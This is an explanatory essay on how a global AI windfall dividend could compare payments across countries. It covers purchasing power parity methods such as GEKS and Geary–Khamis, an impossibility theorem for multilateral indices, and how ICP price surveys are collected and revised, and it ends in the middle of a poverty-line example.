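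The argument about wages does apply to some people in countries with low prices. Taiwan is rich and has low prices, while Haiti is very poor and has high ones. In Taiwan, $100 buys goods that would cost $238 in the United States, and in Haiti it buys goods that would cost $97. The argument is therefore a reason to consider incomes as well as prices, but not to ignore prices, since equal payments in dollars would let a Haitian buy less than half as much as a much richer person in Taiwan could.

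### Whether societies share a measure

All of these arguments assume that one can compare what people in different countries have. The political philosopher David Miller (2005) doubts this in *Against Global Egalitarianism*. He argues against the view that people with similar talent and motivation should have equal opportunities wherever they grow up, but he thinks the difficulty of comparison also affects equality of resources.

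Miller imagines two similar villages. If one has a football pitch and the other a tennis court, most people would say that they have equal opportunities for sport. But if one has a school and the other a church, hardly anyone would say that they have equal "access to enlightenment". People can make these judgements because they share an understanding of which goods can replace each other, but countries don't always share one. Miller supposes that Icelanders have better education and the Portuguese have better leisure, and asks whether either nation is better off overall. He thinks more data would not settle this, because societies define and rank these goods differently.

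Darrel Moellendorf, a defender of global equality, wrote that it would make a child in rural Mozambique as likely as a Swiss bank executive's child to reach that executive's position. Miller replies that this would require open borders and a common language, and that the reasonable version is an equal chance of a similar job somewhere, with the same salary. Simon Caney, another defender, had proposed something like this, with equal chances of reaching positions of "a commensurate standard of living". Miller asks whether Caney means salary, "perhaps adjusted to take account of differences in purchasing power", or a standard of living in some wider sense. A windfall clause that copied Caney's phrase would leave open whether to equalize dollars or goods.

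Egalitarians can answer that the worst inequalities are obvious on any reasonable measure. Miller accepts that a typical citizen of Niger has fewer opportunities than a typical citizen of France on every basic dimension. But he says this doesn't tell us what equality between them would be, and that our concern may really be about poverty. Carl Knight's *In Defence of Global Egalitarianism* replies that Miller treats cultural understandings as the only legitimate way to identify an advantage, an assumption global egalitarians almost always reject. Cohen's winter example supports Knight, since we can recognise that a poor person suffers from the cold without consulting local customs. Barry and Valentini examined a range of objections to global equality and concluded that they do not refute it, even in combination.

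Miller's objection is a greater difficulty for a windfall fund that equalises purchasing power than for one that equalises dollars. To calculate equal purchasing power, someone has to decide when bread in Switzerland and rice in India count as equivalent, which is Miller's football-and-tennis question repeated for thousands of goods. Equal dollars avoid that decision, but they are not neutral either, because they measure a share by its value on world markets, which may not matter to someone who mostly buys local food and housing. Still, a fund only has to equalise a payment, and it can do this without ranking whole ways of life.

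Miller also rejects global equality as a requirement of justice. He thinks that a country's citizens owe each other more than they owe foreigners, and that self-governing nations would not stay equal because their different decisions would lead to different results. These are arguments against a duty to share equally, so they don't apply to a firm that has already promised to do so. Miller's own account of global justice, which includes a human right to subsistence, would suggest promising everyone enough to live on at local prices instead.

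### Shares in something everyone owns

The reason people have a claim to the money can also determine what should be made equal. One possible reason is that everyone partly owns whatever produced it. Van Parijs and Vanderborght apply this idea to the atmosphere, which can absorb only so much carbon before the climate suffers serious damage. They propose capping global emissions, auctioning permits up to the cap and distributing the revenue equally to all people. On the figures they collected in January 2010, Africa had 14.8% of the world's population and 3.6% of its emissions, so it would receive about four times what it paid. The United States, with 4.7% of the population and 20% of emissions, would get back less than a quarter of what it paid.

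This version of the argument supports equal dollars. If the authorities gave each person the same number of permits to sell, a woman in Lagos and a woman in Zurich would receive the same sum, because all permits sell at one world price. The same is true if everyone holds one share in an AI company. Suppose each share is worth $100. Equal purchasing power would require giving the woman in Zurich $340, so the company would have to issue her 3.4 shares and the woman in Lagos less than half of one. It would be hard to justify giving one woman seven times as much as the other of something that belongs to everyone.

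Owning something in common doesn't always mean owning equal fractions of it. In *On Global Justice* (2012), Mathias Risse argues that humanity collectively owns the earth because nobody made it. He distinguishes several forms this ownership could take, including equal division of the earth's resources, and defends a weaker one in which each co-owner should have an equal opportunity to use the resources to meet basic needs. Thomas Pogge reaches a similar conclusion. Van Parijs and Vanderborght describe his proposal as a tax on natural resources that would pay a dividend so that the world's poor can satisfy their basic needs. A fund built on either view would need to know the local cost of food and shelter, but it would not have to pay people whose needs are already met.

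These arguments need a further step to apply to AI, since companies did make their models. Yelizarova argues for a global dividend on the grounds that AI draws on public data and on knowledge that people built up over generations. If that is right, everyone might have a claim to part of the profits, with the rest going to investors and staff. The size of the common part would affect how much each person gets, but the unit for measuring shares would still depend on whether people own equal fractions or have a right to meet their needs.

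Van Parijs and Vanderborght use both units in the same paper, the most direct treatment of price levels in this literature. They would share the carbon revenue equally, with no adjustment for the cost of living, but their proposed basic income for the whole European Union, a "Euro-dividend", would pay perhaps $100 a month in the most expensive countries and less in cheaper ones. Van Parijs repeated the idea in 2013 on a London School of Economics blog, writing that the level can vary "to track the cost of living". The difference makes sense if the carbon payment is a return on property and the Euro-dividend is a floor under people's incomes, although they don't give this as their reason.

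The lower payments were expected to rise as prices and incomes in the member states converged. A worldwide fund would start with much wider gaps between countries, which may not close by themselves. A dividend adjusted to 2026 price levels that paid $100 a month in Switzerland would pay about $86 in the United States, $18 in India and $14 in Nigeria.

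## Why there is no single correct price index between countries

Setting a dividend at $100 a month in Switzerland and $14 in Nigeria requires a single price level for each country. If everything in Nigeria cost the same fraction of its American price, nobody could dispute Nigeria's price level. But Nigeria's prices are low mostly for local services, so statisticians have to average thousands of different price ratios. The natural way to weight each item is by how much people buy, but Nigerians and Americans buy different things, so their weights give different averages. Economists call this the index number problem, and even perfect price data would not remove it.

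### Two baskets and two answers

Suppose Country A is rich and uses dollars, Country B is poor and uses pesos, and a dollar trades for 10 pesos. People in both countries buy only food and services.

| | Price of food | Price of services | Food bought per person | Services bought per person | Spending |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country A | $1 | $4 | 20 | 5 | $40 |
| Country B | 10 pesos | 10 pesos | 5 | 5 | 100 pesos |

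One way to compare prices is to cost A's basket in both countries. It costs $40 in A and 250 pesos in B, so the PPP is 6.25 pesos to the dollar. This is a Laspeyres index, which uses the base country's basket. A Paasche index uses the other country's basket. B's basket costs $25 in A and 100 pesos in B, so the PPP is 4. The economist Irving Fisher favoured the geometric mean of the two, the square root of their product, which is 5.

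| Index | PPP | Price level of B | Payment in B that matches $100 in A | A $200 fund split between one person in each country |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laspeyres (A's basket) | 6.25 | 0.625 | $62.50 | $123 to A, $77 to B |
| Paasche (B's basket) | 4 | 0.40 | $40.00 | $143 to A, $57 to B |
| Fisher | 5 | 0.50 | $50.00 | $133 to A, $67 to B |

Either $62.50 or $40 in B can reasonably be counted as equal to $100 in A. Someone in A who spends $100 on the mix of goods typical there gets 50 units of food and 12.5 of services, which cost $62.50 in B. If she bought the mix typical of B instead, her $100 would buy 20 units of each, which cost $40 in B.

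The answers differ because people buy more of whatever is cheap locally. Services cost four times as much as food in A, so people there buy four times as much food as services. In B the two cost the same, and people buy equal amounts. For every dollar an item costs in A, it costs 10 pesos in B if it is food but only 2.5 pesos if it is a service. A's basket contains proportionally more food, so it gives B a higher price level than B's own basket does.

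Comparisons of income have the same problem. At A's prices, a resident of B consumes $25 worth of goods against $40 in A, or 62.5% as much. At B's prices, she consumes 100 pesos' worth against 250 in A, or 40%. Each country looks richer at the other's prices than at its own. Economists call this the Gerschenkron effect, after Alexander Gerschenkron, who published a dollar index of Soviet machinery output in 1951. An index that makes B look richer also makes B's prices look lower, so a fund that uses it to pay equal purchasing power gives B's residents less money.

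Real data can produce a range just as wide. Neary (2000), in *True Multilateral Indexes for International Comparisons of Real Income*, took 1980 figures for 60 countries and valued each country's consumption at the prices of all 60 in turn. The average American consumed between 27 and 45 times as much as the average Ethiopian, depending on which country's prices Neary used. At market exchange rates, the ratio was 70. On these figures, the payment to an Ethiopian that matches $100 in the United States could be from $38 to $64.

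### A third country

A third country, C, also uses pesos. Its prices are the same as B's, 10 pesos for a unit of either good, but its people are poorer and buy only 4 units of food and 1 of services.

Because B and C have identical prices, the PPP between them is 1. The Fisher PPP between A and B is 5, so the PPP between A and C should also be 5. But comparing A and C directly gives 6.25, because both countries buy four units of food for every unit of services, and that basket costs 6.25 times as many pesos as dollars. A resident of C would receive $62.50 if the fund compared C with A directly, and $50 if it went through B.

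PPPs are transitive if a direct comparison between two countries always agrees with a comparison through a third. The Laspeyres, Paasche and Fisher indices are not transitive. Deaton and Heston (2010) explain in *Understanding PPPs and PPP-based National Accounts* that pairwise indices produce a matrix of numbers, but people need one number per country. The International Comparison Program (ICP), which collects prices and computes PPPs worldwide, covered 176 economies in its 2021 round, or 15,400 pairs.

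The simplest fix is to compare every country only with one central country, but the result depends on which country is chosen. With A at the centre, the PPPs for B and C are 5 and 6.25. With B at the centre, both are 5, and with C at the centre, both are 6.25. This method can suit a narrow purpose, such as Neary's example of a Swiss multinational that might reasonably use Swiss prices to set allowances for its executives abroad. A fund for everyone on Earth has no obvious centre, and Diewert (1999), in *Axiomatic and Economic Approaches to International Comparisons*, notes that giving one country a special role is usually politically unacceptable.

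### GEKS, the method the ICP uses

The ICP averages over all the possible routes between two countries. The name of its method, GEKS, comes from the initials of the statisticians Gini, Éltető, Köves and Szulc. The World Bank's *ICP 2021* describes the calculation, which has four main steps:

1. For each narrow category of spending, such as rice, statisticians compute PPPs from the prices of matching products.
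2. For each pair of countries, they average the category PPPs using one country's spending as weights (Laspeyres) and then the other's (Paasche). The geometric mean of the two averages is the Fisher index.
3. They also calculate the PPP between the same two countries through every other country, and take the geometric mean of all the routes.
4. They do this within each region, then link the regions in a way that leaves the ratio of real spending between any two countries in the same region unchanged.

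In the example, the formula counts the direct route from A to B twice and the route through C once. The GEKS PPP for B is the cube root of 5 × 5 × 6.25, or 5.39. For C it is the cube root of 6.25 × 6.25 × 5, or 5.80. Any route between two of the three countries now gives the same answer.

The averaging makes C's PPP 8% higher than B's, although every price in the two countries is the same. B's PPP has also risen from 5 to 5.39 only because C joined the comparison, which adds $3.86 to the payment in B that matches $100 in A. The World Bank acknowledges that a change in the mix of economies changes the PPP between any two of them. In a single GEKS calculation with 176 economies, the direct comparison between Nigeria and the United States has a weight of 2 in 176, or about 1%, and indirect comparisons through other countries make up the rest.

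GEKS has the advantage of staying as close as possible to the pairwise Fisher indices while making them consistent. It also gives every country the same weight, so Luxembourg's basket counts for as much as India's. This makes it hard for one large economy to dominate the results, but weighting countries equally is odd for a fund whose claimants are people.

### Geary–Khamis, the main alternative

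The Irish statistician Roy Geary proposed a different approach in 1958, and Salem Khamis later proved that its equations have a solution. The idea is to find a single set of world prices and value every country's consumption at them. The calculation rests on two definitions:

- The world price of a good is the average of its national prices, after converting each one at that country's PPP and weighting it by the quantity people consume there.
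- A country's PPP is what its people spend at local prices, divided by the value of the same goods at world prices.

Each definition needs the result of the other, so statisticians solve the two together.

If A and B are the only countries and have equal populations, the world prices are $1.23 for food and $3.08 for services. B's basket is worth $21.54 at those prices and costs 100 pesos at home, so B's PPP is 4.64 pesos per dollar. Population affects the result because countries that consume more have more influence on world prices.

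| Populations | World price of food | World price of services | PPP for B | Payment in B that matches $100 in A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A has ten times as many people | $1.04 | $3.86 | 4.09 | $40.87 |
| Equal | $1.23 | $3.08 | 4.64 | $46.43 |
| B has ten times as many people | $1.52 | $1.93 | 5.80 | $58.00 |

Prices and habits are the same in all three rows, yet the payment to someone in B varies by more than $17.

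Under Geary–Khamis, unlike GEKS, the categories of a country's consumption, such as food and services, add up to its total consumption when valued at world prices. This property helps researchers who study the makeup of economies, and it was the main reason for using the method in the early ICP and in the Penn World Table, a widely used set of income data that grew out of the ICP. It doesn't help a fund, which pays each person a single sum and never has to divide it into categories.

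The drawback of Geary–Khamis for a fund is that its world prices lean towards those of rich countries, which consume the most. This makes poor countries look richer than they are (the Gerschenkron effect), which is why the World Bank prefers GEKS for measuring poverty. The lean is milder than it sounds, since Neary reports that ICP world prices came closest to those of middle-income countries such as Hungary and Italy. Still, it shows up in his 1980 data, which use GEKS under its older name, EKS. The payment that matches $100 in the United States is $46 for an Indian under GEKS and $42 under Geary–Khamis. For an Ethiopian it is $51 and $44, and for a West German $136 and $135, so the choice of method matters most to the poorest recipients.

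Neither method copes well with B and C, whose shops charge identical prices:

| Method, all three countries, equal populations | PPP for B | PPP for C | C's PPP relative to B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher, with A at the centre | 5.00 | 6.25 | 1.25 |
| GEKS | 5.39 | 5.80 | 1.08 |
| Geary–Khamis | 4.78 | 6.25 | 1.31 |

Every entry in the last column should be 1.00. GEKS comes closest because it includes the direct comparison between B and C. Geary–Khamis gives each country a PPP that depends on its own basket, so C's heavy spending on food raises its measured price level.

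### When a true index exists

These formulas all average prices, whereas economic theory starts with a shopper who wants to reach a certain standard of living. A true cost-of-living index is the least she would have to spend to reach it in one country, divided by the least she would have to spend in another. Unlike a Laspeyres index, it accounts for her buying a different basket when prices differ.

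Each pair of countries has a single correct price index if everyone has the same tastes and, at given prices, the share of the budget spent on each good is the same at every income. Economists call such tastes homothetic. The cost of a standard of living u at prices p is then u × a(p), where a(p) depends only on prices. The PPP between A and B is a(p_B) / a(p_A), because u cancels out. These ratios are always transitive.

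A and B fit these assumptions, since people in both countries spend half their money on each good. If everyone always did so, the square root of food times services would measure the standard of living. A resident of A, with 20 units of food and 5 of services, has a score of 10. The cheapest way to reach 10 in B is to buy 10 units of each, for 200 pesos. Dividing 200 pesos by $40 gives 5, which equals the Fisher index. The Laspeyres index of 6.25 is too high because it assumes that someone who moved from A to B would keep buying as much food as before. The Paasche index of 4 is too low because it assumes that someone who moved from B to A would keep buying the same quantities as in B, even though services are relatively more expensive in A.

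C is different because its people spend 80% of their money on food. They may do this because they have different tastes or because they are poor. If poverty is the reason, the true PPP depends on the standard of living being compared. It is 10 pesos to the dollar for people so poor that they buy only food, and close to 2.5 for people so rich that they spend nearly everything on services. Both are true indices, so someone still has to choose whose standard of living the payment should match, and that choice matters most to poor households.

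The evidence contradicts both assumptions. Deaton and Heston write that more than 150 years of research on household spending contradicts the idea of constant budget shares, and Neary's models of the 60 countries fit far better when he lets the shares vary with income. Tastes differ as well. Deaton and Heston note that people in North and South India eat quite different food although relative prices differ only modestly. Some baskets barely overlap. A Thai farm labourer lives on rice and an Ethiopian one on teff, a grain that is impossible to find in Thailand, so there are no common prices to compare. In *Do Irrelevant Commodities Matter?*, Fleurbaey and Tadenuma (2007) proved that the related problem of comparing people without using their preferences for goods they can't get has no general solution, though restricting the preferences or the cases under comparison can make one possible.

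Deaton and Heston conclude that there is usually no unique right answer, and they treat PPPs as statistical averages of prices, not measures of well-being. A fund that uses PPPs should therefore describe its promise as payments that match on average prices.

### Why no method can meet every reasonable demand

A better formula might still avoid the faults of GEKS and Geary–Khamis, even without a true index to aim at. The econometrician van Veelen (2002), in *An impossibility theorem concerning multilateral international comparison of volumes*, proved that no formula can avoid every fault. He considered methods that rank countries by how much they consume, and set four modest conditions:

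- A tiny change in the data can't reverse the order of two countries.
- Prices affect the order in at least some cases.
- A country that consumes more of every good than another ranks above it.
- The order of two countries depends only on their own prices and quantities, and not on data from other countries.

With two countries, Fisher's index satisfies all four. With three or more countries and at least two goods, no method does.

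Suppose data from other countries can't affect the order of two countries, a tiny change in the data can't reverse that order, and a country that consumes more of everything ranks higher. Then each country must have a score that depends only on its own prices and quantities. If two countries consumed the same quantities but one scored lower because its prices were different, a tiny increase in all its quantities would leave its score lower, even though it now consumed more of everything and had to rank higher. Countries with the same quantities must therefore have the same score, so prices never matter.

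Every method in use has to break at least one condition.

| Method | What it breaks |
|---|---|
| Market exchange rates | More of everything means a higher rank |
| One permanent list of prices for all countries | Prices matter |
| Geary–Khamis | Independence from other countries |
| GEKS | Independence from other countries, and more of everything means a higher rank |

Market exchange rates fail because they can rank people who have more of everything below people who have less. If people in B bought 21 units of food and 6 of services, they would have more of both than people in A. But they would spend 270 pesos, which is $27 at the market rate, so they would rank below A's $40.

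The theorem is about ranking countries, but it also applies to a fund that has to calculate payments. A country's real consumption is its spending divided by its PPP, so any full set of PPPs also ranks countries. The theorem doesn't apply to equal dollar payments because calculating them doesn't require a price index.

The theorem shows that every method fails for some possible set of prices and quantities, but not how often this happens with real data. A fund can tolerate some failures more easily than others. Dependence on other countries is one of the easier ones, because payments under the equal-purchasing-power formula already depend on every country's price level. The difference is that the ratio between two countries' payments would also depend on other countries, so a change in Brazilian prices could slightly alter what an Indian receives relative to a Nigerian.

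### Constructive replies

Diewert's approach is to decide which properties matter most. In 1999, three years before van Veelen's theorem, he listed twelve tests, including whether a method treats all countries alike and whether it gives a country a larger share of world consumption when it consumes more. None of the ten methods he studied passed all twelve. Market exchange rates failed six. Geary–Khamis failed three, including the one about consuming more, so a country's measured share could in principle fall when its consumption rose.

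Diewert added an economic requirement that a method be exactly right for some set of tastes flexible enough to approximate many different responses to prices. He calls such methods superlative. Geary–Khamis is not superlative, because it is exactly right only if shoppers never switch between goods or if they treat all goods as perfect substitutes. GEKS is superlative, and Neary names Diewert as its leading defender.

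Neary thinks this defence is too limited. GEKS is exactly right only for tastes in which budget shares don't change with income. With those tastes, Fisher's index is already transitive, so averaging over other countries adds nothing. When budget shares do change with income, GEKS averages comparisons that are inconsistent with one another.

Neary's alternative keeps Geary's world prices but lets shoppers switch between goods as prices change. He first estimates the tastes of one imaginary consumer whose spending best fits the pattern of the whole world. For each country, he works out the standard of living this consumer would reach there on the average income, and then what that standard would cost at world prices. The results, which he calls the Geary-Allen International Accounts (GAIA), add up across goods and countries, but each country's result still depends on data from others. The published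 version, *Rationalizing the Penn World Table* (Neary 2004), showed that Geary's own method matches GAIA when consumers never switch between goods, and may otherwise approximate it poorly.

Deaton and Heston doubt that it makes sense to compare Mexican and Peruvian prices as if both countries were as rich as Japan, or had the average world income. Neary replies that any comparison of living standards needs a reference consumer, and that one who represents the whole world is the least arbitrary choice. A fund that adopted GAIA would have to defend an estimated model of human tastes to people who receive less because of it, which is much harder than defending an average of prices.

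Neary prefers Geary's method to GEKS if GAIA is unavailable, but his results are a reason for a fund to choose GEKS. He measured inequality between the 60 countries with the Gini coefficient, which runs from 0 for perfect equality to 1. It was 0.448 under Geary's method and 0.458 under GEKS. Inequality was higher than both figures under every version of GAIA he considered plausible. GEKS is therefore closer to his benchmark on how poor the poor countries are, which affects payments most.

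The choice of index makes little difference for some purposes. Neary applied the United Nations target for foreign aid, 0.7% of national income, to the consumption of the rich countries in his sample. Total aid was $31.0 billion under GEKS, $0.3 billion (1%) more under Geary's method, and over $1 billion (a little over 3%) more under the better-fitting versions of GAIA. But for a single poor country such as Ethiopia, the choice between Geary's method and GEKS changes the payment by 15%.

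The theorem also seems to rule out a many-country version of Fisher's index that Steve Dowrick and John Quiggin published in 1997. *Multilateral Indices* (Quiggin and van Veelen, 2007) discusses this apparent conflict. Dowrick and Quiggin assume that all countries have the same tastes and constant budget shares, while the theorem covers any combination of prices and quantities. If C's spending on food shows that tastes or budget shares differ, their index loses its justification.

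### What to write in a commitment

A clause that says only "adjusted for purchasing power parity" lets the payer choose the index, and the payer can work out in advance which one would cost it less in any given country. The clause should name the method, source, round and category of spending, for example GEKS price levels for household consumption from the ICP's 2021 round. The ICP released that round on 30 May 2024 (World Bank, *Global purchasing power parities data released for 2021*, 2024). GEKS is the sensible default because the ICP already publishes it, the main advantage of Geary–Khamis is irrelevant to a fund, and payments based on Geary–Khamis tend to be smaller for the poorest countries.

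The fund should then publish what each country would have received under other indices. Neary describes a 1989 conference at which expert advisers to the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and to Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, could not agree on whether to use GEKS or Geary's method. The OECD began publishing complete tables under both. Eurostat insisted on one official set of results, so the GEKS figures came out a year before the Geary figures. The fund can follow both examples by using one index to determine payments and others to show how much depended on the choice.

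For Ethiopia in Neary's 1980 data, the published entry for a payment that matches $100 in the United States would look like this:

| Index | Payment |
|---|---|
| GEKS (determines the payment) | $51 |
| Geary–Khamis | $44 |
| Lowest and highest using any one country's prices | $38 to $64 |

The software for such a table already exists. *International real income comparisons* demonstrates a free package that computes several of these indices from Neary's data.

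The clause should also state that the range is for information and can't be used to reopen a payment. Otherwise, every government could demand the index that gives its own people the largest payment. If the fund compares only some of the world's countries, the clause should fix that list too, since adding a country changes every country's PPPs.

The ICP can change its methods between rounds. Rounds before 2005 used both GEKS and Geary–Khamis (Diewert 2011, *Methods of Aggregation above the Basic Heading Level within Regions*). In March 2025, Diewert compared three ways to link prices across regions for the ICP's advisers, and warned that one of them, a regression method, is unreliable when countries price few of the same products (Diewert 2025, *Basic Heading PPPs and Sparsity of Price Tableaus*). A commitment meant to last for decades therefore needs a rule for when the ICP changes its method.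 The fund could adopt the new official method but calculate payments under both the old and new methods in the first year, so that recipients can distinguish a change in the formula from a change in prices.

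## How purchasing power parities are measured and how far off they can be

Every PPP index depends on prices collected in shops, clinics and rental markets in nearly 200 economies. Collectors can't find identical goods everywhere, and the ICP surveys most countries only every few years, so a fund that names its index, ICP round and spending category can still pay the wrong amount. New results have often moved a country's PPP by around 20% from the previous figure, and the 2005 results more than doubled China's.

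### From a shop to a published PPP

Before anyone collects prices, the ICP's global and regional offices agree on a list of items, such as a bag of rice, and describe each one closely enough for collectors in different countries to find the same thing. Since the 2011 round, the ICP has used one global core list, and each region adds items that suit its own shoppers, as Deaton and Aten (2014) explain in *Trying to Understand the PPPs in ICP2011*. No country can find everything on the list, so statisticians in Nigeria, for example, price what they can and average the results from different shops into one national price per item.

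They then group the bag with other kinds of rice in a basic heading, the smallest category for which countries record spending. Below that level nobody knows how much people spend on each item, so the ICP has to average the prices without spending figures. It uses a regression that splits each price into three parts:

ln(price) = item effect + country effect + remainder

The item effect reflects price differences between products, such as a litre of cooking oil costing more than a litre of milk almost everywhere. The country effect gives the PPP for the heading. The remainder covers everything else, such as milk being unusually expensive in one country.

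The way prices are averaged can change a PPP considerably, as an invented example for wine shows. An ordinary bottle costs $8 in a rich country and 80 pesos in a poor one, while a bottle of Bordeaux costs $20 in the rich country and 800 pesos in the poor one. If the two wines count equally, the PPP for wine is 20 pesos to the dollar. If the ordinary wine counts three times as much as the Bordeaux, the PPP is about 14. For people who never buy Bordeaux, it is 10. In the 2005 round every item counted equally, but since 2011 collectors have marked which items are important in their country so that the formula can give those more weight.

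Statisticians then use GEKS, the averaging method described earlier, to combine the headings. Regional bodies do this first for their own members: the African Development Bank for Africa, the Asian Development Bank for most of Asia, and Eurostat and the OECD for most rich countries. The World Bank then links the regions into one table.

Linking moves all the countries in a region up or down together, leaving the ratios between them unchanged. Deaton and Schreyer (2021), in *GDP, Wellbeing, and Health*, compare the linking factors to tectonic shifts that move whole continents. A fund can trust the ratio between a Nigerian's payment and a Kenyan's more than the ratio between either payment and an American's.

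### Where statisticians have to use judgement

Ideally, the items used to compare prices are identical in both countries and commonly bought in both. Few items meet both conditions when the countries are very different. If price collectors insist on identical goods, they end up pricing imports that hardly anyone in a poor country buys, which makes the country look expensive. If they accept whatever is typical, they may record a low price for a shirt made of thinner cloth, which makes the country look cheap.

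Housing is even harder to compare, since no two flats are the same. The ICP's standard method compares rents and the amount of housing people have, adjusting for quality. Until the 2021 round, the Asia and Pacific region used a shortcut that assumed people consume housing roughly in proportion to everything else. Replacing it changed measured household consumption by 5.5% in Thailand, the largest change, and by less than 1% in India, according to slides for the World Bank's *International Comparison Program (ICP) Technical Advisory Group (TAG) Meeting* (2025).

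Government schools, clinics and offices mostly charge no market price, so statisticians compare what governments pay people in matching jobs. Suppose a nurse earns $300 a month in a poor country and $6,000 in a rich one. On pay alone, nursing costs twenty times as much in the rich country. If the nurse there has better equipment and treats twice as many patients, it costs only ten times as much per patient. The ICP makes this kind of productivity adjustment. In 2024 its technical advisers asked for proposals to revisit that adjustment and the way the programme links regions on education and health care, as the World Bank (2024) reported to the UN Statistical Commission.

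These problems are another reason for a fund to use PPPs for household consumption, which leave out government services and construction. Those PPPs still include rents and what people pay for private schools and clinics.

### Four rounds of revisions

Each new round lets statisticians check the figures they had been carrying forward from the previous one.

| Round | New results compared with figures carried forward from the previous round |
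|---|---|
| 2005 | Consumption PPPs much higher: 2.6 times in the Philippines, 2.3 in China, 2.1 in Indonesia, 1.9 in Nepal, 1.4 in India and Bangladesh |
| 2011 | Consumption PPPs lower in most poor countries, undoing about 40% of the 2005 increase in a typical region |
| 2017 | China's economy 19% larger and India's 16% larger, with no regional pattern |
| 2021 | Differences in line with those of earlier rounds, by the technical advisers' judgement |

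A higher PPP means that local money buys less, so the 2005 revision cut China's estimated household consumption by more than half. A fund that had been paying a Chinese recipient $20 to match the purchasing power of $100 in the United States would have had to pay her $46, although prices in China had not changed. At the time, the jump seemed to come from better data. The previous round, in 1993, had a poor reputation, China had never officially taken part before, and India had been absent since 1978.

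The 2011 results, which the World Bank published in 2014, went the other way. Laurence Chandy and Homi Kharas estimated that if the poverty line stayed at $1.25 a day in 2005 prices, the new PPPs alone would cut the number of people counted as poor in 2010 from 1,215 million to 571 million. "Alas, no one stopped being poor," Deaton and Aten (2014) wrote in a shorter article, *New price adjustments reshape world yet again*.

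Their explanation is that the 2005 round linked the regions badly. It relied on 18 "ring" countries to price a special list of more than 1,000 items. Collectors in Cameroon, Kenya, Senegal, Zambia and Sri Lanka had to find a 2003 or 2004 Bordeaux, a front-loading washing machine with a set spin speed, and an air-conditioned Peugeot 407. Such things were rare and expensive there, if they were sold at all. The weights added to the problem. Few people in Cameroon fly, so the high price of air travel there hardly affects their cost of living, but a comparison between Cameroon and Britain weights that price by the average of the two countries' spending. The ring included four countries from sub-Saharan Africa but only one from western Europe, Britain, so a few comparisons like this one set Africa's estimated price level.

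Deaton and Aten tested the idea by recalculating prices in both rounds using only the same 18 countries, then comparing the change with each country's own inflation figures. In the poorer ring countries, prices appeared to rise far less between the rounds than inflation implied, as expected if the 2005 prices had been too high. South Africa, where shops stock the goods that rich countries buy, had results like those of a rich country. As a separate check, they measured how far price levels in the affected regions had shifted relative to income. Using both methods, they estimated that the 2005 round overstated consumption PPPs by 18–26% in Africa, Western Asia and the rest of Asia outside Japan.

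They admit to reading a great deal into 18 data points, though a third method, by Robert Inklaar and Prasada Rao, gives similar results for consumption. The explanation also works better for regions than for individual countries. It accounts for the shift in Asia as a whole, but not for why the 2005 round raised the Philippines' PPP so much more than India's.

Since 2011 the ICP has linked regions using prices from every country and has kept its methods largely the same. Deaton and Schreyer found the 2017 results close to what they would have expected from the 2011 round, except for China and India. They measured the same inequality between countries whether they used the new results or carried the old ones forward. This consistency makes the figures easier to use, but it is weak evidence that they are right, because a method with an undetected flaw would repeat the same error in each round.

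The pandemic delayed the next round from 2020 to 2021, and price collection continued into 2022. Apart from Asian housing, the main change in method affected the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet republics. The ICP had linked them to the world through Russia alone and now uses prices from all of them. This changed GDP estimates for other regions by less than 0.5%. The World Bank noted that the effect on the group's own members was within the usual gap between results carried forward from an earlier round and newly surveyed ones, where differences of 20% either way "are not uncommon".

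When the ICP published its 2021 results, it also revised its 2017 figures, and the World Bank then adjusted its series for 2012 to 2016 to match. The PPP used to calculate a payment can therefore change years after the payment is made. A clause should base each payment on the PPPs available on a stated date and rule out recalculating past payments.

### Years and countries without a survey

Between rounds, the World Bank updates each PPP by relative inflation. Deaton (2012), in *Consumer price indexes, purchasing power parity exchange rates, and updating*, found that in the two latest rounds the surveyed PPPs had consistently differed from those that inflation predicted. The formula is:

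new PPP = old PPP × (1 + local inflation) / (1 + US inflation)

Updating a PPP by the difference in inflation would be slightly wrong even with perfect data, because each country's inflation index uses its own shopping basket, while a PPP uses both countries' baskets. Suppose Indians spend half their money on food and Americans a tenth. Food prices rise by 20% in both countries and no other price changes. Inflation is 10% in India and 2% in the United States, so the formula raises India's PPP by about 8%. A new survey would show that every price ratio between the two countries was unchanged, but until it came out the formula would overpay Indians by about 8%.

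The ICP's staff calculated that the sharp rise in food prices between 2005 and 2011 had a small effect compared with the revisions that followed. Poor inflation data may matter more. Some countries use out-of-date baskets or collect prices only in cities, and some governments interfere with the price index.

Even where the data are reasonable, the choice of inflation measure changes the relative size of payments across countries. India's consumer price index rose by 50.4% between 2005 and 2011, while the price measure for household spending in its national accounts rose by only 38.3%. In China, the consumer price index rose by less than the national accounts measure, 19.6% compared with 30.4%. Using consumer price indices instead of the national accounts would have raised an Indian's payment relative to a Chinese person's by 19%.

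Ravallion (2011) argued for also accounting for economic growth, since prices tend to rise as a country gets richer, and expected this to shrink the revisions. Deaton and Aten replied that a sound consumer price index would already include this effect.

The four-country example used IMF price levels of 0.21 for India and 0.16 for Nigeria in 2026. The IMF has used the 2021 ICP round since October 2024, so both figures depend on about five years of updating. The ICP's own release extended PPPs only to 2023, and only for GDP. A fund that bases payments on household consumption therefore needs rules for who updates the PPPs and with which inflation series.

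For countries with no survey to update, the ICP predicts the PPP from a regression fitted to the countries it has surveyed. In the 1993 round the prediction came mostly from income per person, so it was only as accurate as the link between income and prices. A regression on income alone would give Haiti a very low price level, but the IMF's figure is slightly above the American one. Haiti took part in the 2017 round but not in 2021, so the IMF's figure isn't based on a 2021 price survey either.

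The 2021 release covers 176 surveyed economies and 19 with predicted results. The ICP withheld its predictions for Yemen, North Korea, Liechtenstein and Monaco because they fell outside the range of the model, and for Cuba and Venezuela because the input data were unreliable. About 100 million people live in those six countries. A fund that promises everyone an equal share in purchasing power would have no official figure for calculating payments there, so it would need a fallback, such as the average price level of neighbouring countries with similar incomes.

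### The new poverty line

In June 2025 the World Bank moved its poverty statistics to the 2021 PPPs and raised its extreme poverty line from $2.15 to $3.00 a day, according to its slides for the *ICP Inter-Agency Coordination Group Meeting* (2025). This 40% rise is a poor measure of how wrong the earlier prices were. The World Bank sets the line by converting the national poverty lines of very poor countries into PPP dollars, and it updated those national lines as well as the PPPs.

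Suppose a country's poverty line is 900 shillings a day and its PPP is 360 shillings to the dollar, so the line is $2.50.

| Change | Line in PPP dollars | A household spending 1,000 shillings a day |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.50 | $2.78, not poor |
| New prices cut the PPP to 300 | $3.00 | $3.33, not poor |
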